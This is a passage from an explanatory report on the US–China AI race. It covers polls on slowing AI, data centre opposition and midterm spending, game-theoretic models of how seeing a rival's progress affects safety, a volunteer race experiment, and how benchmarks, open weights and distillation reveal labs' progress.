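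*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent of respondents in the Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind China. Trump's voters were more inclined than others to prioritise staying ahead, favouring a pause by only 44 to 40 percent, compared with 58 to 28 percent among voters on the left.

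In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, taken from 16 to 18 September, most Americans wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Both would be possible if China slowed down even more. Otherwise, a president could claim public support for either speeding up or slowing down.

In an AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). A larger Chinese lead could make competition a higher priority. *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026) reports that more than a third of Americans already considered China the world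 leader in AI in a Pew Research Center survey published in July.

A pollster could measure the effect of naming China by asking half of a sample whether AI development should slow down, and the other half whether it should slow down even if China moves ahead. None of the published results described here include this test. Comparing different polls is a poor substitute because their questions also differ in other wording.

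The timing may also have raised concern, since all the 2026 polls in the table followed Amodei's essay and the attack on Hugging Face. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of people were concerned about a threat to human survival. Nobody knows how long concern will stay that high.

### Support for military AI in nine countries

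Worry about AI does not necessarily lead people to oppose its military use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey that the polling company Ipsos ran in January 2026, with 1,000 respondents in each of nine countries. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents also rated how far they agreed with statements about the benefits and risks of AI in general, with 7 as the strongest agreement.

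| Country | All six uses | Analysing satellite images | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | Benefits of AI | Risks of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.39 | 5.50 | 4.98 | 5.24 | 4.56 |
| Taiwan | 5.30 | 5.40 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.12 |
| Spain | 5.15 | 5.30 | 4.87 | 4.69 | 5.28 |
| Italy | 5.00 | 5.19 | 4.65 | 4.45 | 4.99 |
| France | 4.97 | 5.39 | 4.42 | 4.25 | 5.43 |
| United States | 4.88 | 5.22 | 4.31 | 4.55 | 5.30 |
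| Germany | 4.83 | 5.33 | 4.15 | 4.25 | 4.91 |
| Finland | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.22 | 4.11 | 5.07 |
| United Kingdom | 4.61 | 5.08 | 3.89 | 4.37 | 5.39 |

Respondents in every country gave the least support to the system that kills without human intervention, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. Small differences between countries mean little because people in different countries may use the scale differently. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in overall support, and the rest was among people within each country.

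People who thought AI would benefit society were the most supportive of its military use. With other factors held constant, support was 0.45 points higher for each extra point of belief in AI's benefits, and 0.17 points higher for each extra point of willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to autonomous weapons made almost no difference to overall support, but it was associated with lower support for the system that acts without human intervention.

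Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, by 0.10 points for each point of perceived risk. One explanation is the security dilemma. People who think AI is dangerous and expect other countries to build it may want their own military to have it too. Jungherr and colleagues also suggest that some people consider AI important and rate both its risks and its benefits highly. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, we can't use it to distinguish between these explanations.

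For each use, about a fifth of the American respondents gave no rating. Opinions this unformed can be influenced in the way Zaller described. The survey included no question about the speed of development, so its results show that the public accepts governments' use of military AI but can't show whether it wants them to race.

### Data centres and state laws

Public pressure has had its clearest success in stopping data centre projects. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $98 billion worth of American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. In the November 2026 elections, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

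Large majorities of voters, including most Republicans, opposed having a data centre in their own community, according to the exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Their reasons often have little to do with the AI race. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) attributes the backlash more to electricity bills than to abstract fears about the technology.

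In Richardson's equations, local opposition adds to *a*, which represents the cost and fatigue that hold a side back, even if the residents have no opinion about China. But a company refused permission in one city can build in another or abroad. By the third test, then, a council that rejects a data centre drives the delay at that site, but it drives a slowdown in frontier AI only if enough other places refuse too.

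State legislatures have acted on the technology itself, but more cautiously than the polls might suggest. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener requiring developers of the largest models to take steps to prevent catastrophic harm. A year later he signed a narrower Wiener bill, now the state's law on safety plans and incident reports. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's, and neither law limits how fast a lab may work.

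State AI laws have been hard to override. After the Senate refused to ban them, Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge them in court, which he could do without Congress.

### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

Two networks funded by rival parts of the AI industry tried to influence who was elected to Congress. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules, and its funders include Anthropic and Amodei. Both worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

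Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit. At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But many of the 48 were in safe seats, so their wins are weak evidence of the money's influence. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, which is hard to reconcile with 41 wins unless Stan counted a narrower set of races.

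*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts competitive races separately from safe ones. Of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, the side backed by the cryptocurrency and AI industries had lost nine. This is weak evidence about the effect of AI money, because one cryptocurrency group alone had spent $166 million.

In the race most closely connected to AI regulation, held earlier, in June, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. He lost even though Public First spent $15 million to support him, more than the $8 million Leading the Future spent to defeat him. Leading the Future's success also hurt it, because Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees. According to an analysis by The Intercept that HR NEWS relayed,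 only 5 percent of the direct spending by the two biggest AI networks went to contested races in the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the industry's change of tactics to a backlash in both parties.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio defeated Republicans after making data centres central to their campaigns. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) also describes strong national support for Democrats, which would have helped these candidates anyway. Data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but CBS News found that they were not the most important issue.

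The election will affect investigations sooner than laws. From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena lab leaders without the president's consent, and Senator Ed Markey has promised many subpoenas. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so 41 senators can usually block regulation.

Some politicians have already moved towards the public's view. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Trump signed his voluntary accord with six companies five weeks before the vote, perhaps to reassure worried voters, but he kept rejecting a slowdown. So far, public opinion has made opposing regulation politically riskier, but it has not made a lab or the White House slow down.

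### Public opinion in China

Xi faces no competitive election, but his government watches for discontent. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help to 2,103 county governments. Officials were more likely to reply to messages that threatened collective action or a complaint to their superiors. Complaints about AI may therefore matter more to a local official than to the Politburo. In 2024 taxi drivers in Wuhan objected that driverless cars from the technology company Baidu were taking their work. The dispute spread online, but Baidu kept expanding the service.

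The Chinese public appears more enthusiastic about AI than the American public. In the nine-country survey, China had the highest average for AI's benefits and the lowest for its risks. But Ipsos used an online panel, which underrepresents people who rarely use the internet, and respondents may have been careful about what they said. *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg, 2019) used a method that let people hide their individual answers, and estimated that direct questions overstate support for the Chinese government by about 25 percentage points. Questions about AI are less sensitive, so the error may be smaller, but nobody has measured it.

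Evidence about pace and competition is even thinner. Pollsters in China cannot freely ask whether Xi is handling AI well, a question AP-NORC asked about Trump. On Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, Liu and Widder found engineers who cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software, while state media presented the model as proof that American controls had failed. Some informed people therefore disagree with the official story, but it is unclear how many.

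Chinese leaders may still face something like audience costs. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), Jessica Chen Weiss argued that Beijing sometimes permits nationalist protests to show foreign governments that retreat would be dangerous at home, and suppresses them when it wants room to compromise. It allowed protests after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but prevented them in 2001 after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided. If the same holds for AI, Xi would find it harder to slow Chinese labs once he had encouraged the public to see slowing down as surrender. But Weiss's cases concern military incidents and disputes with Japan, and there have been no comparable protests over chips or models.

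## What models and experiments say about seeing a rival's progress

Better information might have calmed the naval scare of 1909, when British ministers overestimated how many battleships Germany would soon have. But an accurate count can also show that a rival is close behind, which gives both sides a reason to hurry. Game theorists have asked whether a technology race becomes safer with more visibility, meaning that competitors see more of a rival's progress, sooner or more accurately. Their answers differ partly because competitors in some models see how strong a rival is, while in others they see whether it has slowed down.

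### Trading safety for performance

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as an advanced AI system. Each state has a capability, *x*, which represents resources such as wealth and military budget and is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each state then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*.

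The winner uses the technology, which works with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. At a safety level of 0.8, the chance of disaster is 20 percent. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here η is enmity, or how much a state loses when its rival wins safely. At an enmity of 0.9, the rival's safe victory is worth 0.1 to the state, barely better than a disaster.

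A contest function turns performance into a chance of winning:

chance that state 1 wins = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. As *m* grows, the better performer wins more often. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are searching for something new and high when they are improving a technology that already works.

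In this model, decisiveness concerns whether the side that performs better reaches AGI first. The dispute over whether the first country to reach AGI could dominate the world concerns enmity rather than decisiveness, because it is about how much the loser would lose.

The effect of decisiveness is easiest to see when two states are equally capable and both know it. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, it loses ε/2, because it wins half the time and is then less likely to succeed. Its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth ηs. These effects balance when s = 2/(mη), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With an enmity of 0.9, the results are:

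| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Safety chosen by two equal states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 55% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.22 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.04 |

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations. Capabilities are unknown if neither state knows even its own, private if each knows only its own, and public if each also knows the other's. The rules are otherwise the same, so any difference in risk comes from what the states know.

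### A worked example

The model extends an earlier one from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams compete to build the first true AI and the team with the highest performance always wins. This is the limiting case in which decisiveness is infinite. If there are two competitors and their capabilities are private, each chooses a safety level of x/(1 + η). If their capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap between the two capabilities divided by η. Safety cannot exceed 1 in either case.

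If capabilities are private and enmity is 0.9, a leader with a capability of 1.0 chooses a safety level of 1.0/1.9, or about 0.53, whoever its rival is. The chance of disaster is therefore about 47 percent.

If capabilities are public, the safety level of a leader with capability 1.00 depends on how far behind the rival is. When the rival is at 0.91, the gap is 0.09 and the leader's safety is 0.10, which leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster. The leader can choose full safety, with no chance of disaster, if the rival is at 0.10 and the gap is 0.90.

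Against a rival at 0.91, the leader lowers its safety to 0.10 so that the rival gains nothing by cutting its own safety to win. If the leader chose 0.11, its performance would be 0.89, and the rival could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.02. That would give the rival an almost 2 percent chance of success, worth nearly 0.02. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.011 (0.11 × 0.1) to the rival, so it would cut. When the leader's safety is 0.10, the rival would have to go below 0.01 to win, and a victory for the leader is already worth 0.01 to the rival.

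For this leader, knowing the rival's capability reduces safety if that capability is above about 0.53 and increases safety if it is below. So even in the simplest model, the overall effect of visibility depends on how often rivals turn out to be close.

### When public knowledge is more dangerous

The average risk also depends on μ, which measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is large, differences in capability are usually too big for a reckless competitor to make up. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two competitors at an enmity of 0.9:

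| Maximum capability (μ) | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 82% | 81% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

When capabilities are private, only weak competitors take great risks, and a weak competitor wins only if its rival is also weak. This quickly becomes rare as μ, the importance of capability, grows. When capabilities are public, two strong competitors will also take great risks if they are close. Armstrong and colleagues called this the "curse of too much information", although they noted that public knowledge can be safer when enmity and μ are both low. Even at an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is slightly safer in the first two rows of the table.

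The main result of Emery-Xu and colleagues is that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, private knowledge is riskier until decisiveness (*m*) reaches about 6, and public knowledge is riskier above that. When decisiveness falls, two states that know they are close soon stop cutting corners, because doing so no longer wins them much. A weak state that cannot see its rival reduces its risk-taking more slowly, because it still assumes that it is probably behind and needs to take risks.

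High decisiveness makes public knowledge more dangerous only if capability also matters enough. At a μ of 1.44, the two risks are almost identical when decisiveness is infinite, as the table shows, and at lower values of μ public knowledge remains safer.

In this model, the race is safest when competitors do not know their own strength, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Leading labs in 2026 can compare their models' test results with those of rivals' models, so the practical choice is now between each lab knowing only its own strength and all labs knowing one another's.

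In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argued that the leading labs did not behave as the 2013 model predicts, because they regularly published results about capabilities and still invested significantly in safety. They attributed this to progress being too uncertain for cutting corners to be worth the risk. But a lab may also invest in safety because its customers want reliable products, or because its leaders do not regard a rival's victory as a catastrophe. The labs' behaviour is therefore consistent with moderate decisiveness but does not establish it.

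Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Training a larger version of a model that already works looks like improving an existing technology, which suggests high decisiveness. Finding a new method, such as the one behind reasoning models, looks more like a search. A leader's belief about *m* matters as much as its true value, because a leader convinced that the smallest lead settles the race will cut safety even if luck actually decides the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that exaggerated claims about rapid and certain progress can by themselves raise the risk.

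The number of competitors also affects the risk. With a μ of 2 and an enmity of 0.9, going from two competitors to five raises the risk from 30 to 64 percent if capabilities are private, and from 38 to 64 percent if they are public. Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams as one remedy.

### Four historical illustrations

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with one historical case for each combination of information and distance. The table shows the risk taken by the side that was behind, or believed it was.

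| Case | Information | Gap | Risk taken | Their account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Private | Small | Low | It built six bombs in secret, and no rival raced to match it |
| Race for intercontinental ballistic missiles | Private | Large | High | Americans believed they were far behind and built missiles rapidly |
| Space race | Public | Small | High | After Sputnik, Eisenhower gave the American satellite project higher priority |
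| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low | States such as Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability but chose not to race |

The missile race doesn't fit the model well. The "missile gap" was an error, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged it by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". States in the model may lack information, but nobody can deceive them. The model is also about the safety of a new technology, whereas the Americans were building more missiles of a known type. The case supports the narrower point that credible evidence of Soviet weakness might have slowed the American build-up.

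The remaining cases in the table also have other possible explanations. South Africa had no obvious competitor racing to build the same weapon at the same time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came with inspections, access to peaceful nuclear technology and the threat of retaliation, so its members had reasons for restraint besides knowing that they were behind. After Sputnik, Eisenhower also faced political pressure at home. The four cases illustrate the model but can't test it, because they were chosen to fit its four boxes.

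Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as their example of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast how long the work would take. Spending rose sharply, and in 1945 the scientists went ahead with the first test even though some still worried, despite reassuring calculations, that it might ignite the atmosphere. The sequence fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, so enmity rose along with decisiveness, and their effects cannot be separated from this one case.

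### Enmity, the loser's tests and regime type

In the model, greater enmity never makes the race safer, whatever the states know about each other. The leader cares who wins if it loses, so it fears a close rival less when that rival is an ally. A state that can accept its rival's victory has less reason to risk a disaster to prevent it. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that Washington would have taken fewer risks in developing the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany.

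They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Competitors usually run risky tests before anyone wins, and the attack on Hugging Face began in such a test. When the loser's safety also counts, each side benefits less from its own caution and so chooses less safety. If capabilities are unknown, enmity is 0.9 and both sides' safety counts equally, each side chooses 55 percent of the safety it would have chosen if only the winner's counted, unless it was already at the maximum. A government that watches only the leading lab would overlook the danger from its competitors.

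Democracies tend to take more care than autocracies to avoid military casualties, so Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies also regard a technological disaster as worse than autocracies do. Under that assumption, races between autocracies are the most dangerous. A democracy also chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to choose less safety.

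The mathematics shows that a race is at least as safe when the competitors care more about avoiding a disaster, but the link between that concern and holding elections is an assumption. In public, Trump has been more dismissive of AI's dangers than Xi. Public statements are poor evidence of what risks either man would accept, but they are a reason to look at particular leaders' beliefs before relying on regime type as a proxy.

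### What the model leaves out

In the model, each state is a single decision-maker who knows its own capability, sees its rival's and sets the safety level. In practice, information reaches some people and not others. An intelligence agency may know that a Chinese lab is close while the officials who decide about safety rules do not, or a chief executive may see a rival's test scores before the safety team does. The people who learn the news first can also choose whom to alarm. Seeing a rival's progress could therefore raise the risk by strengthening one faction among the decision-makers, even if a single well-informed leader would have stayed calm.

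The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues treats capability as fixed, so a state that discovers a close rival can respond only by changing its safety level. But states usually respond to a rival's success by spending more, as the United States did after Sputnik, and this is the only kind of reaction in Richardson's equations. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify their assumption by arguing that such races are too short for budgets to change much. That is doubtful for AI, where companies have raised hundreds of billions of dollars during the race. Extra spending might widen the gap and make the leader feel safer, or narrow it and create the dangerous case of two close rivals.

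The modeled race also happens only once, while real labs compete repeatedly. A lab that loses its lead can regain it a few months later, and a lab that cuts back on testing can expect rivals to notice and respond. Repetition can make competitors more careful, because each has something to lose in the next round, but it also gives them more chances to take risks.

Information in the model comes from outside and is always correct. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real states choose what to reveal and spy on what their rivals hide. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

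### Races that unfold over time

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race between two states whose knowledge grows as they compete. In each period, the states decide whether to use a risky technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. Chance affects how fast each state learns, so the one behind may catch up.

In this model, whether a closer race is more dangerous depends on the level of enmity and the follower's capability. If enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower accepts being behind, and the risk rises once it catches up. But a fairly capable follower gambles when enmity is high, so the race becomes safer if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. A runner level with the leader has a chance of winning honestly and one far behind gives up, but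 one slightly behind may win only by cheating. For AI, this suggests that a strong competitor in second place could be more dangerous than two equal competitors, so seeing a small gap might alarm the follower more than seeing none.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study a different kind of visibility, in which competitors watch each other's conduct. They take up Amodei's call to pace the frontier and ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them. In their model, each firm can choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed and change it at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Once the best AI model gets ahead of safety research, the firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits.

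If the danger is low, neither firm will hold back for long. If the danger is high, racing is no longer stable, because a leader does better by slowing down even if its rival never slows down. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Each firm can keep to the safe pace because it knows that racing would make the other race too.

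That threat works only if the other firm notices. Labs use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before rivals can see a new model. Suppose the safe pace is half of full speed and the delay is six months. A firm that secretly goes at full speed will be three months of full-speed work ahead when its rival finds out. If the danger is low, the firms don't hold back even with no delay. If it is in the middle range, they can keep to the safe pace only when the delay is short enough. If it is high enough, they can keep to the safe pace however long the delay is.

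Their result is an argument for Amodei's proposal to admit evaluators to the labs, because the evaluators could report that a lab had sped up or slowed down before a release revealed it. In this model, secrecy hurts even a lab that wants to slow down, since it cannot prove to its rival that it has done so. OpenAI created the opposite problem in October 2026 when it resumed training without announcing it, because rivals could think it was still holding back.

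More visibility does not always help. *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If each learns of the other's stop only after a long delay, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time, and it is possible that neither ever stops.

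They then suppose that each firm suspects its rival might never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes, and if trust is high, they will very probably stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection of whether a rival has stopped can make things worse, up to a point. A firm that would have stopped at once may now prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped first, because the wait is shorter. If both reason this way, neither stops. Once detection is fast enough, early stopping becomes stable again. A half-working system for verifying pauses could therefore do more harm than none.

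In the early-warning model, labs decide whether to show each other evidence of danger, which is a third thing a rival might see. A lab could also, in principle, reveal that it had paused without revealing how capable its best model was. Revealing only the pause would often be safer than publishing the model's scores, if Emery-Xu and colleagues are right about decisive races and Fudenberg and Koh are right about reciprocity.

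### Volunteers in an AI race

Experiments can show whether people behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online and paired them as heads of rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half.

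The payments in each round also favoured unsafe choices. Each player earned 1 unit of the experiment's currency if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If the players chose differently, the unsafe one earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who had advanced further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

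Anyone who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback was the share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Over an expected nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average about 61 units each at 10 percent risk, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. Players in the 60 and 90 percent groups therefore had a strong shared interest in restraint, but each was tempted to pull ahead.

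The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onward. The results supported neither hypothesis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent were no safer than those facing 60 percent, and both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. A player's general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict unsafe choices. After seeing these results, the researchers added a group facing a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

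Fernández Domingos and Han then explored what predicted unsafe choices. In their fullest analysis, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into about 65 percent. This figure applies to players who had just chosen Safe and were in an average position in the race. By the same pattern, a rival's safe move made a safe reply more likely.

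This effect is estimated at about 2.3 or 2.4 times in simpler analyses, but only about 1.3 times in the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs. The lower estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks throughout.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out the player's first move. In a simpler version, players who were ahead instead seemed slightly more inclined to choose Unsafe. Position probably matters, but this experiment gives no reliable estimate of how much.

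The volunteers also differed from lab leaders. Nearly half were South African, their average age was 28, and they could lose at most a few pounds. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the models above concern disasters that harm everyone. People facing a shared disaster might be more careful, or they might leave the caution to others. *Humans Are More Diverse* later had language models play the same race and extended it to more than two companies.

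The most important limitation of Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment is that every player always saw the rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position. The experiment can show how people respond to this information, but not whether they would have been safer or more reckless without it. A player who saw nothing might have assumed the rival was reckless and chosen Unsafe from the start.

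A direct test would have pairs of players run the same race but randomly vary what each pair can see. Players would see only their rival's position, only its moves, both, neither, or both after a delay of several rounds. If the models are right, hiding positions should help most when players are close and a small lead is decisive, while hiding moves should make it harder for two cautious players to stay cautious.

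## How rivals' progress becomes visible, and how leaders react

Every volunteer in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment saw the rival's position and last move after each round. Labs and governments never get such a complete view, so they have to combine several kinds of evidence, each with its own delays and gaps.

| Channel | What outsiders learn | How soon | What they miss | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
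| Benchmarks and leaderboards | How a released model does on set tasks | Hours to weeks after release | How it does on other tasks | Labs, investors, journalists |
| Open weights and papers | How the model does on any test, and part of its design | On release or soon after | Training data, failed experiments, full cost | Researchers, government testers |
| Access to a closed model | How the model answers | On release | Weights, methods, abilities that safeguards block | Customers, rival engineers |
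| Satellite images and permits | A data centre's size and power supply | Often months before it opens | Who uses the chips, and for what | Analysts, intelligence agencies, residents |
| Executives' posts | A leader's plans, or what the leader wants others to believe | Within minutes | Whatever the author leaves out | Journalists, investors, officials |

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and a leaderboard ranks models by their results. Some rankings are based on people's preferences rather than correct answers. The evaluation company Arena, for example, shows people answers from two unnamed models and asks which they prefer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

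Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. Epoch AI points to evidence that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public tests.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's launch in September 2026 shows how a correct number can mislead. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests AI systems on unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two sets of results for Astra on launch day.

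The foundation's standard set-up is the same for every lab's models. It lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other set-up uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, among others:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up with OpenAI's features |
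|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with OpenAI's features at the lowest reasoning setting than without them at the highest. The run that scored 99.9 percent also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Both headline scores are accurate, but they are useful for different purposes. The 62.7 percent score is the better one for a lab comparing Astra with its own model, because the standard set-up treats all models alike. An official who wants to know what people could do with Astra should give more weight to the 99.9 percent score, because any developer can switch on the same features.

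The error arose when people compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was 99.9 percent for Astra against 7.8 percent for Sol, but only Sol's score came from the standard set-up. TNW had published this comparison itself. The fair comparison is 62.7 percent for Astra against 7.8 percent for Sol, which is still a very large improvement.

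Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar change to the software around Sol and shown how much it affected the score. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 percent, cleared every level with software that Nvidia built. A rival who compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Claude's 30.2 percent would therefore have greatly overestimated the gap between the models.

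Other published numbers changed too. OpenAI revised five figures in its launch post after publication, and the score it reported for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a mathematics benchmark went from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, initially gave Astra the same Intelligence Index score as the model Astra replaced. Officials could have argued either that Astra was a leap or that nothing had changed, depending on which test they cited.

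ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but did not claim the model was AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they leave out much of what makes real work difficult.

### Weights, copying and construction sites

Published weights let outsiders run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's. But a lab may announce a model before it publishes the weights. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it promised the weights for 27 July. Until then, developers could use the model but could not inspect or modify it, as Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

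Papers can reveal more about methods, but readers may misunderstand them. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million. Many people later took this as the cost of matching OpenAI, although the paper had stated that the figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments.

Anyone can study a closed model by paying to use it, so competitors can see a rival's progress. They can also copy some of that progress through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot tried to copy Claude's abilities this way through fake accounts, in over 3.4 million exchanges, according to Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*.

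These accusations are hard to settle. China's government has called them unfounded, and The Straits Times notes that the two countries would need to agree on what counts as improper distillation and how to gather evidence of it. Labs can protect themselves by showing users less of what their models produce. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

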